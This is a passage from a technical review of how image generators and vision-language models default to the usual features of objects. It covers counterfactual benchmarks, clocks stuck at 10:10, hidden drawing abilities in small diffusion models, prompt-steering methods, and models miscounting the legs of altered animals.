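Lei and colleagues argue that extensive training causes "prior lock-in", in which a model's knowledge of the world becomes so entangled with its knowledge of appearances that stronger priors make it harder to draw counterfactual images. Their example is Qwen-Image, which scored higher than FLUX.2-dev on factual prompts (0.837 against 0.815) but lower on explicit counterfactual ones (0.338 against 0.425) over five runs judged by Qwen3-VL.

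The rest of their results do not fit this claim. With Gemini-3-Pro as judge, FLUX.2-dev scored higher than Qwen-Image on both kinds of prompt, and the four closed models scored highest on both. In the published table, factual and explicit scores correlate at about 0.96 across all 14 models and 0.93 across the ten open ones. The zeroing rule creates some of this correlation, since a model that fails a factual prompt also loses the counterfactual score. Even so, models that were better at ordinary scenes were generally better at altered ones.

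The claim could still be true, because a factual score measures drawing skill as well as the strength of a model's priors. The closed models may have strong priors but follow prompts well enough to overcome them. A proper test would require training copies of one model on sets of images that differ only in how common the usual feature is.

### Rare pairs, altered rules and different words

Three smaller experiments on the ten open models help narrow down the cause of the low scores. In one, Lei and colleagues took 113 pairs of concepts that rarely appear together from an earlier dataset and had Gemini-3-Pro supply a matching common pair for each. The models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. Each model scored 0.07 to 0.15 lower on the rare pairs, a far smaller drop than the one between factual and explicit prompts in the main test.

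The two drops are not strictly comparable, since the tests used different items and scoring rules. A rare pair is also an easier request than a variant. A picture of a cat in a submarine can show an ordinary cat in an ordinary submarine, whereas a three-legged cat requires a change to the cat itself. Good results on surprising combinations are therefore weak evidence that a model will draw unusual members of a concept.

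Another experiment used simple symbolic scenes to test 33 rules in normal and altered forms, such as gravity that points left. The models scored between 0.19 and 0.61 on the normal rules and between 0.07 and 0.53 on the altered ones. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both. Much of the models' difficulty with altered rules may therefore come from difficulty depicting any rule, rather than from a preference for the usual outcome.

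The last experiment replaced nouns in the explicit counterfactual prompts with descriptions, as one might write "a small whiskered pet that purrs" for "cat". If the noun triggers the usual features, avoiding it should help. All ten models improved, by 0.01 to 0.09, with the largest gain for FLUX.2-dev. For half of them the gain was at most 0.02, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. A description also gives the model more detail than a noun, and that detail might itself help. Lei and colleagues conclude that the words themselves are not the main source of failure.

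They also suggest that rewording helps diffusion models more than unified models, which use one network to both interpret and draw images. The results provide little support for this, since the unified model Show-o2 gained 0.06, more than three of the four diffusion models did.

The choice of procedure made a larger difference for BAGEL, one of the unified models. Adding a reasoning step before drawing raised its explicit score from 0.29 to 0.42 and its implicit score from 0.15 to 0.26, with Gemini-3-Pro as judge. Its factual score also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82, so the reasoning step improved the pictures generally.

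### Which features resist change?

CF-World's average combines many kinds of change. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed comparison. The researchers needed pictures that contradict expectations for their experiments, so they asked Gemini to edit existing ones, for instance to give an animal exactly three legs or to turn an octagonal stop sign into a diamond. Two people then answered a question about each picture without knowing the intended answer. The researchers kept a picture only if both people gave the intended answer and found the quality acceptable.

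| Feature changed | Edited pictures | Accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of an animal's legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4% |
| Position of one object relative to another | 208 | 80 | 38.5% |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6% |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9% |
| Shape of a traffic sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2% |

The gap between legs and colours is far too large to be chance, but not every rejected picture shows a model enforcing the usual features. The two people also rejected pictures for hidden or unclear legs, visible traces of editing and blur. Some of the gap reflects how hard the pictures are to judge, because one leg can easily hide another, while an animal's colour is visible from almost any angle. Wang and colleagues note this limitation and say the rates are consistent with a preference for familiar configurations. Applying the same rules to pictures of ordinary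 four-legged animals would give a baseline rejection rate.

The order of the features suggests two possible explanations. One, which follows from Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory, is that a model can recolour an animal patch by patch, but the number of legs is a property of the whole body. Sign shape fits this explanation less well, because a sign's outline is also a property of the whole, although a flat sign is much simpler than an animal.

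The other explanation is that the easy edits asked for features that are normal for something similar. The signs in the experiment came in six shapes, and each shape requested for one sign was the normal shape of another. The requested colours were also normal for other things, so a model asked for a pink tiger could use what it had learned from pictures of flamingos. But no familiar animal has one, three or five legs, and the edits to direction asked for objects facing up or down, which none of the source pictures showed. If this explanation is right, a tailless cat should be easier to draw than a three-eyed one, because many animals have no tail and hardly any have three eyes. One could test this by comparing the existing edits' acceptance rates for two and four legs with those for one, three and five.

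An older benchmark shows a similar difference between colour and number. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested five open models on 27 kinds of failure, with 25 to 30 prompts for each, and a person judged every picture. On prompts that assign colours to objects, such as a red sheep driving a white car, four of the models succeeded at least 93% of the time, and the oldest, Stable Diffusion XL, succeeded 40% of the time. On prompts that specify exact numbers of objects, none of the models produced a correct picture.

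One of these counting prompts is for two apples and three bananas on a plate. A plate has no usual number of apples for a model to enforce, so this failure shows a general weakness at counting, which probably also accounts for some of the failed leg edits.

FineGRAIN also has a category for reversals of the normal relation between two things, such as a unicorn riding a man. The best two models, Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, each succeeded on 6.7% of these prompts, and two others on none. With about 30 prompts, 6.7% means two correct pictures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. Hayes and colleagues wrote all their prompts to provoke failures, so the rates do not apply to everyday use. They did not test the normal versions, such as a man riding a unicorn, so the results don't show how much of the failure comes from the reversal. All five models are from 2025 or earlier,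 so these figures are best treated as a baseline for measuring progress.

### A glass of wine filled to the brim

The best-known failure of this kind is the full wine glass. Photographs usually show wine glasses partly full, and older image models drew them that way even when users asked for a glass filled to the brim. In *Why Can’t ChatGPT*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user had tried adding reference lines in millilitres and calling the glass a beer mug, but succeeded only by exaggerating grossly. Another thought this happened because restaurants never fill a wine glass to the top, whereas people do fill mugs.

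OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* announced a new image generator for ChatGPT in March 2025. Windows Central reported that a Reddit user had found the new tool could draw a glass filled to the brim. A later post in *Why Can’t ChatGPT* says that the older model, DALL-E, had trouble with this and that the problem appears to be solved. The improvement is probably real, but these reports rest on a few users' pictures and give no success rate.

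*Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four older models, released between 2022 and 2024, could draw requested fractions of round objects such as pizzas and pies. Only about 20% of the pictures came within 10 percentage points of the requested fraction, roughly what random fractions would achieve. The correlation between the requested and drawn fractions was almost zero. The models often drew the whole object or a conventional slice.

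### Clocks that show ten past ten

Clocks allow a more exact test, because anyone can check the angles of the hands. Advertisers have set watches to 10:10 for decades, so this position is a usual feature of clocks in photographs. Güzelant and colleagues asked the same four models for clocks showing 48 times. Fewer than 1% of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. The average error was about 90 degrees, which is what random hand positions would produce.

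*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested 52 models on one day in October 2026, asking for pictures of three identical clocks. When the prompt gave no time, all three clocks showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures. Cazzaniga then asked the 20 most recent models for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. All three clocks were right in 34% of the pictures when the prompt gave the times in digits, and in 30% when it described the position of each hand in words.

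Two AI models read the clocks without being given the times requested in the prompts. They put 96% of the clocks in the same class, such as "correct" or "10:10". However, both models could make the same errors, and no person has yet checked a sample of the readings they agreed on.

When the prompt gave the times in digits, 43% of the individual clocks were right, and 34% of the pictures had all three right. If each clock had succeeded or failed independently, only about 8% would have. Success was concentrated in a few models. The table gives the results for six of them from a second platform, where Cazzaniga generated 18 pictures per model and condition. The last column is for prompts that included a simple drawing of the three clocks.

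| Model | Clocks at 10:10, no time requested | Pictures fully correct, time in digits | Pictures fully correct, with drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Flare | 20 of 54 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 of 54 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 46 of 54 | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 54 of 54 | 3 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Flux.3 Image | 53 of 54 | 0 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
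| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 of 54 | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

Some developers, but not all, have solved the clock problem for these three times. Flux.3 Image shows that a newer generation of models does not automatically bring the improvement. Nano Banana Pro had the best scores in CF-World but drew all three clocks correctly in only 3 of 18 pictures, so a high average over many kinds of change is a poor guide to performance on a particular one.

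Seedream 5 Pro drew 10:10 on 85% of clocks when the prompt left the time open, yet it got every requested time right. This is strong evidence that a model can have a strong default without enforcing it. Ideogram 4.5 hardly ever drew 10:10 by default but never got all three requested times right, so something other than a pull towards 10:10 must have caused its failures.

When the prompt gave the time in digits, 44% of the wrong clocks from the 20 recent models showed 10:10. The others had swapped or overlapping hands or showed some other wrong time. A benchmark that records only whether a picture is correct would count these errors together and overstate how often models enforce the usual features.

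In an earlier trial, six pictures showed the requested time as text on the clock face, for instance in the date window, while the hands stayed at 10:10. The prompt had clearly affected these pictures, but the model had not converted the time into hand angles.

Giving the model the angles in a drawing often helped, and raised the share of fully correct pictures on the first platform to 75%. MAI Image 2.5 had set every clock to 10:10 regardless of the prompt text, but with the drawing it got all nine pictures right. Some models also copied the drawing's flat, plain look, so part of the gain may come from simpler clock faces being easier to draw or read.

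Güzelant and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, on about 10,400 more clock pictures. Its accuracy stayed below 1% when the prompts gave the time only in words. But when it received the angles of the two hands as numbers, it placed both hands correctly on 63% to 78% of clocks, depending on which program read the clocks.

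## Can a model draw variants it does not draw by default?

A model that fails to draw a requested variant may be unable to draw it, or may be able to draw it but only when prompted or sampled differently. A model that is unable to draw the variant needs new training, but otherwise a change to the wording or the sampling procedure may be enough. One failed picture isn't enough to tell which is the case. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, compare this to the distinction in cognitive science between competence and performance. For example, a bilingual person who normally speaks one language is still competent in the other.

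A success can show that a model is able to draw a variant, but failures are weaker evidence that it cannot, because an untried input might still work. The less information a method gives the model about the variant's appearance, the better its successes are as evidence of a hidden ability. For example, if someone adds a little noise to a photograph of a three-eyed cat and has a diffusion model remove the noise, the result will probably have three eyes because the photograph supplied them.

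### Combinations withheld from training

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards and goldfish in new colours but had difficulty with pandas, changing the background or lighting instead of the panda's colour. They suspect that the training set had no pandas in other colours. It is hard to check whether a large model's training set contained a particular variant, so they trained small diffusion models on pictures whose contents they controlled.

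Each picture showed a circle or a triangle that was red or blue and large or small, which makes eight combinations. The main training set contained large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one feature: large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. The network received a code with one digit per feature instead of a caption, so a text encoder could not have caused the failures.

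The concept distance between two combinations is the number of features in which they differ. A small blue circle is at distance 1 from the nearest training combination, because it differs from a small red circle only in colour. A small blue triangle is at distance 2.

The model learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, and finally the small blue triangle. By the 4th pass through the training set, it drew roughly the right shapes and sizes. Until about the 10th pass, it strongly favoured red, the colour of three of the four training combinations. It drew blue shapes at distance 1 after about 20 passes and small blue triangles after about 40. The model had been enforcing the usual colour, and it stopped after more training on the same pictures.

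The last combination appeared suddenly, which Okawa and colleagues explain by multiplication. A small blue triangle requires the right shape, colour and size all at once. In their simplified calculation, the model has the same probability p of learning each of n abilities at every training step, and never loses an ability once it has learned it. The probability that it has all n after t steps is

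P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

If a model has a 50% chance of having each of three independent abilities, it has only a 12.5% chance of having all three. At 90% each, the chance rises to 73%. In the experiment, the model learned colour last, which delayed its ability to combine all three.

Some of the suddenness comes from the scoring. Three classifiers estimated the probabilities that a picture had the right shape, colour and size. The score was the product of the three probabilities, which stays low until the last of them rises. This is still a sensible way to score the pictures, because if the request is for a small blue triangle, a small red one is wrong.

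Okawa and colleagues also varied the number of training pictures of one combination from 0 to 300. About 10 pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to quickly learn to change colour. It learned to change shape only after the number of pictures of large red triangles passed a threshold. If the same holds for cats, a model may need quite different numbers of pictures to learn about missing tails and unusual fur colours.

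The combinations in the training set also mattered. One set contained circles, but its only small objects were blue triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Further training on large blue triangles did not correct this, and further training on small circles made the model forget combinations it had learned earlier. This looks more like a missing ability than a hidden one, although Okawa and colleagues did not test whether an intervention inside the network could produce small circles.

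The researchers repeated the main experiment on photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the features. The order of learning was broadly the same, but the model learned one combination withheld from training before it learned the combinations it was trained on. They attribute this exception to the gender imbalance in the photographs.

### Abilities that the prompt does not reach

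Park and colleagues tested for hidden abilities directly. They trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and withheld small blue circles. They also varied the "concept signal", their term for how much a picture changes when one of its features changes. For instance, a stronger contrast between red and blue raises the signal for colour.

Models learned a feature faster when it varied more conspicuously in the training images. When asked for a small blue circle, they at first drew mostly small red ones if size differed more conspicuously than colour, and large blue ones if colour differed more. Both of these combinations were in the training data.

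Park and colleagues then saved copies of one model at many stages of training and asked them for small blue circles in three ways. The plain method used the ordinary code for colour and size. Overprompting exaggerated the colour in the code, for example from red, green and blue values of (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). The third method, a latent intervention, added a component for "blue" to the network's internal representation of the request.

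The model was trained five times from different random starting points. With plain requests, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never succeeded. Overprompting and the latent intervention worked consistently from about 6,000 steps. So for roughly 2,000 steps or more, the model could draw small blue circles but did not do so when asked plainly.

Interventions such as adding "blue" failed before about 6,000 training steps, so their later success depended on something the network had learned by then, not simply on forcing the colour onto the picture. Guidance also began to help only after this point.

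Park and colleagues conclude that the network learns in two phases, first to vary size and colour independently and then to connect requests with this ability. To test this, they inserted the fully trained network's request-processing part into copies saved earlier in training. In runs where plain requests eventually worked, these copies could then draw small blue circles from about the stage at which the interventions had begun to work. This supports the view that the earlier copies had lacked only the connection between the request and the ability.

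The second phase does not always finish. Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women wearing hats. After 2 million training steps, the model still failed to draw women wearing hats when plainly asked, although a latent intervention could make it produce such pictures from about 500,000 steps. In a similar experiment with smiling instead of hats, plain requests eventually succeeded.

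They also tested the effect of incomplete captions. They give the example of a text-to-image model that drew a red strawberry when the prompt asked for a yellow one. They trained small models on red triangles and on red and blue circles, and removed the word "red" from some of the triangle captions. Then they asked for a blue triangle, which the training set did not contain. Models trained with complete captions drew a blue triangle. As more captions lacked the word "red", the triangle came out purple, and when all of them lacked it, the triangle came out red.

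This is a small version of the caption experiment that earlier research on large image models lacked. It shows that leaving a usual feature out of captions can cause a model to enforce it. The model had come to associate "triangle" with red, much as a model may associate "cat" with tails, but it kept some ability to draw blue triangles. When half the descriptions of red triangles lacked the word "red", overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, whereas plain requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

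### Why progress can reverse

*Swing-By Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024) studies a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. A network receives a list of numbers and has to return the same list. Each number stands for a feature, and each group of training examples is centred on a list with only one feature present. In the test, the network has to return a list with all the features present, much as an image model might have to draw a small blue circle after training on small red and large blue ones.

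For the simplest network, which has one layer and starts with very small weights, the output for feature k after training time t is close to the correct value multiplied by

1 − e^(−a_k t), where a_k = σ_k² + μ_k²/s.

Here μ_k is the strength of the feature's signal, σ_k is how much the feature varies within a group, and s is the number of features. With two features of strength 1 and 2 and very little variation, a_k is about 0.5 for the weaker feature and 2 for the stronger one, so the network learns the stronger one four times as fast. The formula also predicts that more variation speeds up learning. This may be related to Zhao and colleagues' finding that networks trained on about 20 combinations of features kept to those combinations, while networks trained on about 80 also produced new ones.

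During training, the output of a two-layer network can move towards the right answer, turn away, and then approach it again, which Yang and colleagues call swing-by dynamics. Some of the network's connections pass a feature straight through, and others leak one feature into another. At first they all grow, and if a leak happens to have the right sign, the presence of "small" can push the output towards "blue", so the network seems to be learning the combination. As the connection for the strongest feature grows, it suppresses these leaks, and the output turns back towards a combination from the training data. Later, the connection for the weaker feature grows, and the output approaches the right answer again.

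The error on the withheld combination therefore falls, rises and falls again. Yang and colleagues found the same reversal in a diffusion model trained on coloured circles. So a model that briefly improves at drawing a variant during training has not necessarily learned to control the feature. In the theory, a model can also fail permanently, because the early connections can suppress a weaker feature so much that it never develops.

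These experiments show that a diffusion model can have an ability that its prompts do not bring out, but they do not show how common this is in large models. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to large models. Park and colleagues point out that the features they tested were simple, whereas real concepts often form hierarchies or depend on relations between things. The withheld pictures also combined feature values the models had already seen, so the results may apply better to tailless cats than to three-eyed ones.

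### What large models do by default and on request

*DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate metrics to test large text-to-image models. The Does-It Metric measures how varied a model's pictures are when the prompt leaves a property open, as in "a table in a living room". The Can-It Metric measures whether the model produces a particular value of that property when the prompt specifies it, as in "a glass table in a living room".

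The benchmark covers 30 everyday concepts, 494 attributes and 14,641 prompts that name an attribute. Teotia and colleagues generated 30 pictures for each of these prompts and as many again from prompts that named none. A vision-language model then estimated the probability that each picture showed each possible attribute. For an attribute a, the score is

S(a) = average probability of a − average probability of the other attributes of the same type.

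The Can-It Metric is the average of S(a) over prompts that ask for a. The Does-It Metric is 1 minus the average absolute value of S(a) over prompts that name no attribute. A higher Does-It value means the attributes are more evenly balanced.

Suppose each cat either has a tail or doesn't, and the judge is always right. If 98% of cats drawn by default have tails, S is 0.96 for a tail and −0.96 for no tail, so the Does-It value is 0.04. If 90% of cats are tailless when the prompt specifies no tail, the Can-It value is 0.80. The model has a very strong default but usually follows the prompt.

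LDM2.1 and LDM3.5L are versions of Stable Diffusion, and Flow-Int is an unreleased model. All four models used a guidance scale of 7.5.

| Model | Parameters | Does-It | Can-It |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger models follow requests better but are less varied by default. The evidence for this is weak because they compared only four models, and the largest scored lower on requests than LDM3.5L. Their guidance experiment is more convincing because it changed one setting of a single model. Raising the guidance scale of Flow-Int from 2 to 7.5 lowered its Does-It value from 0.839 to 0.802 and raised its Can-It value from 0.261 to 0.315. The earlier calculation about guidance predicts both changes.

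Many attributes that rarely appeared by default appeared on request. All the models mostly drew passenger aeroplanes, wooden tables and perched birds, but some could draw military aeroplanes, glass tables and flying birds when asked. LDM2.1 drew refrigerators in few colours by default but produced other colours when the prompt named them. These models had strong defaults without enforcing them, as did the model that drew most clocks at 10:10 but got every requested time right.

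Every model had trouble with requests for beds "without pillows" or "without blanket". Flow-Int often failed to draw convertible cars, and FLUX.1-dev had difficulty with boats on land, though other models could draw them. These results alone do not show whether the models lacked the ability to draw these variants.

In a few cases, however, the models produced an attribute by default but not on request. LDM3.5L drew birds with closed wings when the prompt did not mention wings, but had difficulty when the prompt asked for closed wings. Flow-Int showed the same pattern with full refrigerators. The models could draw these features, so the failure must lie in how they responded to the prompt. This is direct evidence of hidden ability in large models, because the features appeared without any intervention.

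Teotia and colleagues also compared the defaults of one version of Flow-Int with its training set, CC12M, a collection of about 12 million captioned pictures. Across all combinations of concept and attribute, the scores for the training pictures and the generated ones correlated at 0.85. In both sets, for instance, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls rare. The same vision-language model scored both sets, so its errors may account for some of the agreement. Flying birds were one exception: they were fairly common in the training set, but the image model rarely drew them unless prompted to.

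The benchmark provides little evidence about very strange variants, because many of its attributes came from Llama 3.1, a language model instructed to keep the prompts natural. A glass table, for example, is unusual among the images a model draws by default, but it is still an ordinary object.

### Steering a network without retraining it

If a network can already draw a variant, changing how it generates pictures may make the variant appear. One such method, R2F, moves from a frequent concept to a rare one during denoising. Given "a bearded apple", a language model picks out the beard and finds something that often has one, such as a bearded person. R2F uses the bearded person to help establish the beard as it moves towards the apple.

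In *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared R2F with their own method, CI-Diff. They used RareBench, which has 40 unusual prompts in each of eight categories, five for single objects and three for several objects together. The table shows a language model's scores for how well the pictures showed the unusual attributes. SD stands for Stable Diffusion.

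| Category | SD 3 | SD 3 with R2F | SD 3.5 | SD 3.5 with CI-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 70.0 | 78.0 | 80.0 | 93.0 |
| Shape | 87.5 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 89.5 |
| Texture | 62.0 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 90.5 |
| Action | 71.0 | 70.5 | 76.5 | 91.0 |
| Complex, one object | 80.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 91.5 |
| Objects joined together | 68.0 | 68.5 | 77.0 | 87.0 |
| Relation | 72.0 | 63.0 | 74.0 | 76.5 |
| Complex, several objects | 78.0 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 88.0 |

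In this comparison, R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3's average score only from 73.6 to 75.1. It helped most with textures but lowered the scores for shapes and relations. The average human rating rose somewhat more, from 75.1 to 78.6. Since Jiang and colleagues developed a competing method, their results may understate what R2F can do.

*Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation* (2025) attributes R2F's main weakness to the borrowed concept. When R2F borrows from a bearded person to draw a bearded apple, other human features carry over and may badly distort the apple. The paper proposes a more gradual transition from frequent to rare prompts, and reports more coherent pictures that fit the prompts better across several diffusion models.

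CI-Diff compares the unusual prompt c, such as "a hairy octopus", with an ordinary prompt b, such as "an octopus". At each step, it adds the difference to the normal guided estimate ε̂:

ε̃ = ε̂ + s (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, b)).

The number s sets the strength. The ordinary prompt acts somewhat like a negative prompt, but a negative prompt replaces the empty prompt, while here the program adds this comparison to normal guidance.

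CI-Diff can strengthen a model's existing response to the prompt but cannot create one. By the same approximation as for guidance, the extra term takes the ratio of a picture's probabilities under the two prompts and raises it to the power s. If "a tailless cat" doubles the odds of a tailless picture compared with "a cat", then with s = 5 the extra term multiplies the odds by 2⁵, or 32. The term does nothing if the model treats the prompts alike, and it makes the error worse if the word "tailless" makes a tail more likely.

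Large values of s distort the object. At s = 9, an octopus became extremely blurry. To limit the distortion, CI-Diff also generates an ordinary picture of the object, extracts its outline and uses the outline to guide most of the denoising. In addition to generating this picture, CI-Diff computes three noise estimates at each step, whereas normal guidance computes two.

With CI-Diff, Stable Diffusion 3.5's average score rose from 79.1 to 88.4, and its average human rating rose from 78.1 to 90.9. The gain was only 2.5 points for relations between objects. CI-Diff doesn't change the network's weights or give it a picture of the variant, so these results are fairly good evidence that the network already had abilities that ordinary prompts did not fully use.

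But not all of the gain comes from isolating the unusual attribute. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the ordinary prompt with an empty one, so that the extra term only raised the guidance scale, the scores still improved over Stable Diffusion 3.5 alone. An irrelevant prompt, such as "a car" for "a hairy frog", also helped somewhat, although the matching prompt worked best overall.

The outline could also be a problem for variants that lack a part, such as a tailless cat. If the reference picture shows an ordinary cat, its outline probably includes a tail, so the method may restore the tail that the user wants to remove. Jiang and colleagues did not test this, and RareBench has no category for unusual numbers of parts.

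*DCR* (2026) takes a related approach to requests such as a snowy beach or a rainbow at night. It makes the rare part of the prompt less specific to find the direction in which the model drifts by default, then removes the part of the guidance that points in that direction. It reports that images match rare prompts better, with no loss of visual quality. Like CI-Diff, it requires no retraining, so its successes also suggest that the network could already draw these scenes.

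### Methods that supply more information

Other methods give the model a plan, an example or new training, so their successes are weaker evidence that it already had the ability. *Replace in Translation* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) breaks an unusual scene into a series of edits. To draw a cat astronaut riding a horse on the moon, the program first draws a man riding a horse on grassland. It then replaces the grassland with the moon and the man with the cat. The language model DeepSeek-R1 plans the replacements, and a checking step returns to the previous picture if a required object is missing.

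This method included 91% of the requested objects in scenes with two objects and 45% in scenes with five. Li and colleagues report that it performed much better than several standard image models. It requires a series of pictures and checks instead of a single generation. The final scene depends on an external plan and on intermediate pictures, so the result does not show that the image model could have drawn the scene from the original prompt.

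The measure also covers only whether each object is present, so a cat with a tail would pass even if the user wanted one without. Editing an ordinary picture does not guarantee an unusual animal either, since many of the leg edits in the earlier experiment were rejected.

Reasoning about the request before drawing can turn an implied result into an explicit description, which may be easier for the image generator to use. In CF-World, a reasoning step raised the scores of the unified model BAGEL, which suggests that BAGEL normally leaves some of its abilities unused. When a separate language model does the reasoning, it may add knowledge that the image model lacks. Reasoning requires additional computation, and a mistake in it can lead to the wrong picture.

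A better description does not help if the generator cannot use it. RPG, another method in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, uses a language model to rewrite a prompt in detail and assign its parts to different areas of the picture. It still failed to show the running when given the prompt "a sunflower with legs running". Replacing nouns with descriptions in CF-World likewise brought only small gains.

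A user can also provide a picture of the variant. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from one picture of a combination that was not in the model's training data. The method adds different amounts of noise to the picture and follows the model's score from each noisy version to a nearby peak of probability. Different peaks match different aspects of the picture, such as its colour or shape. The method selects several peaks and combines them into a new distribution, which guides the denoising in place of a prompt.

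The first test used coloured handwritten digits, with 40 of the 160 combinations of digit, digit colour and background colour withheld from training. The score was F1, which is high only if the generated pictures both resemble real examples of the combination and cover their variety. The method scored 63.0% when its pictures were compared with real examples other than the input picture. Using the closest training combination instead scored 6.5%, partly because it often produced the wrong digit.

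The method did worse on photographs of celebrities, where its F1 was 15.6%, below the 20.2% from generating pictures close to the input. Wang and colleagues then used 256 of the method's own pictures to train a small add-on to the network and a new label for the combination. This raised F1 to 24.7%, so the new pictures covered more of the variety among real faces, but FID worsened from 140.3 to 160.1, so they matched real faces less well overall.

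These results are mixed evidence of hidden ability. The peaks come from the model, which was not retrained in the basic version, but the input picture shows exactly which combination to produce. Wang and colleagues also tested only new combinations of known features, and they describe learning new features as an unsolved problem. The method might therefore work less well with a picture of a three-eyed cat than with a picture of a known animal in a new colour.

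Fine-tuning (training an existing model further) can add a missing ability. Li and colleagues describe DreamBooth, a method that ties a particular subject to a rare word, so a user could in principle teach a model about their own three-legged cat. The model may fit the few examples too closely, which DreamBooth tries to prevent by also training on pictures that the original model generated. Another risk is that the model forgets other combinations, as happened in the experiment by Okawa and colleagues when it learned small circles.

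When a model draws a variant after fine-tuning, the new pictures may have taught it to draw the variant, or they may have connected a word to something it could already draw. A more informative test would keep the network fixed and train only the numbers that represent the new word. If the network then drew three-legged cats in new poses and settings, it would almost certainly have been able to draw them before the training.

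## Do networks that look at pictures also assume the usual features?

Vision-language models often report an animal's usual features even when the picture shows something else. When shown a picture of a three-legged bird and asked how many legs it has, most answer two. Image generators enforce usual features in a similar way, but here the unusual feature is already in the picture and the model only has to report it.

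### Three-legged birds and five-legged mammals

*Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. To make the animal pictures, the researchers had o4-mini list 100 well-known animals, then had Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side and add one leg. They checked the pictures by hand and kept only those that clearly showed the extra leg. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

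They made the altered logos with image generators too, and used code to draw the pictures for the other five tasks. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models.

| Task | What the pictures show | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | One extra leg | 2.1% |
| Logos | Car and shoe logos with altered parts | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 9.3% |
| Chess pieces | One piece missing or replaced in the starting position | 26.3% |
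| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 2.3% |
| Optical illusions | Classic illusions, and versions that reverse the right answer | 50.9% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern of the grid | 22.4% |

Overall accuracy averaged 17.05%, and accuracy on animal legs was 2.12%. GPT-4.1 answered 9.5% of the leg questions correctly, and none of the other models reached 1%. The illusion questions inflate the overall average because they have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would get half of them right. Without them, the average is 11.4%.

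The same models answered every question correctly on 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, 75.7% of their answers were those Vo and colleagues had predicted for a model that ignores the alteration, such as four legs for a five-legged puma.

In the patterned grids, the number of circles or tally marks rises regularly from the edge to the centre, except in one cell. About 43% of the answers gave the number that would have continued the pattern. A model can therefore apply a pattern from a single picture to an exception in that picture, even when there is no well-known fact to recall.

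The leg results are ambiguous, however, because every altered animal has exactly one extra leg, so a model that misses a thin leg gives the same answer as one that relies on the usual number. Two further experiments make it less likely that missed legs explain the whole result. When the researchers removed or changed the backgrounds, average accuracy across the seven tasks rose to 38.1%, and the share of predicted answers fell to 35.1%. They also trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image encoders, the parts that convert a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier counted legs with 95.3% accuracy, so the encoders' output contained the information needed to count them.

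A related problem arose in generating images for the test. When asked for an Audi with five rings in its logo, Gemini 2.0 Flash often drew the usual four.

### Looking at a part or recalling it

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test that separates miscounting from recall more clearly. It has 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and a version edited to have a different number of some part, such as a cottage with three chimneys or a giraffe with five heads. Many edits change the number by more than one, so a model that miscounts slightly will often not give the usual number. Google's image generator Nano Banana made both versions, and people checked every pair.

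Each question offered four numbers, including the correct one and the usual one. Across 16 models, average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the edited ones. The usual number made up 77% of the errors on edited pictures, compared with about a third if the errors had been random. When the models had to supply the number themselves, accuracy was similar, at 90.9% on normal pictures and 46.8% on edited ones.

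People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and 97.5% on the edited ones, so the edits were easy to see. But the comparison somewhat favours people. Each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, whereas each model gave a single answer. The participants had also passed a qualifying test in which six of the ten pictures were edited, so they knew that strange animals might appear.

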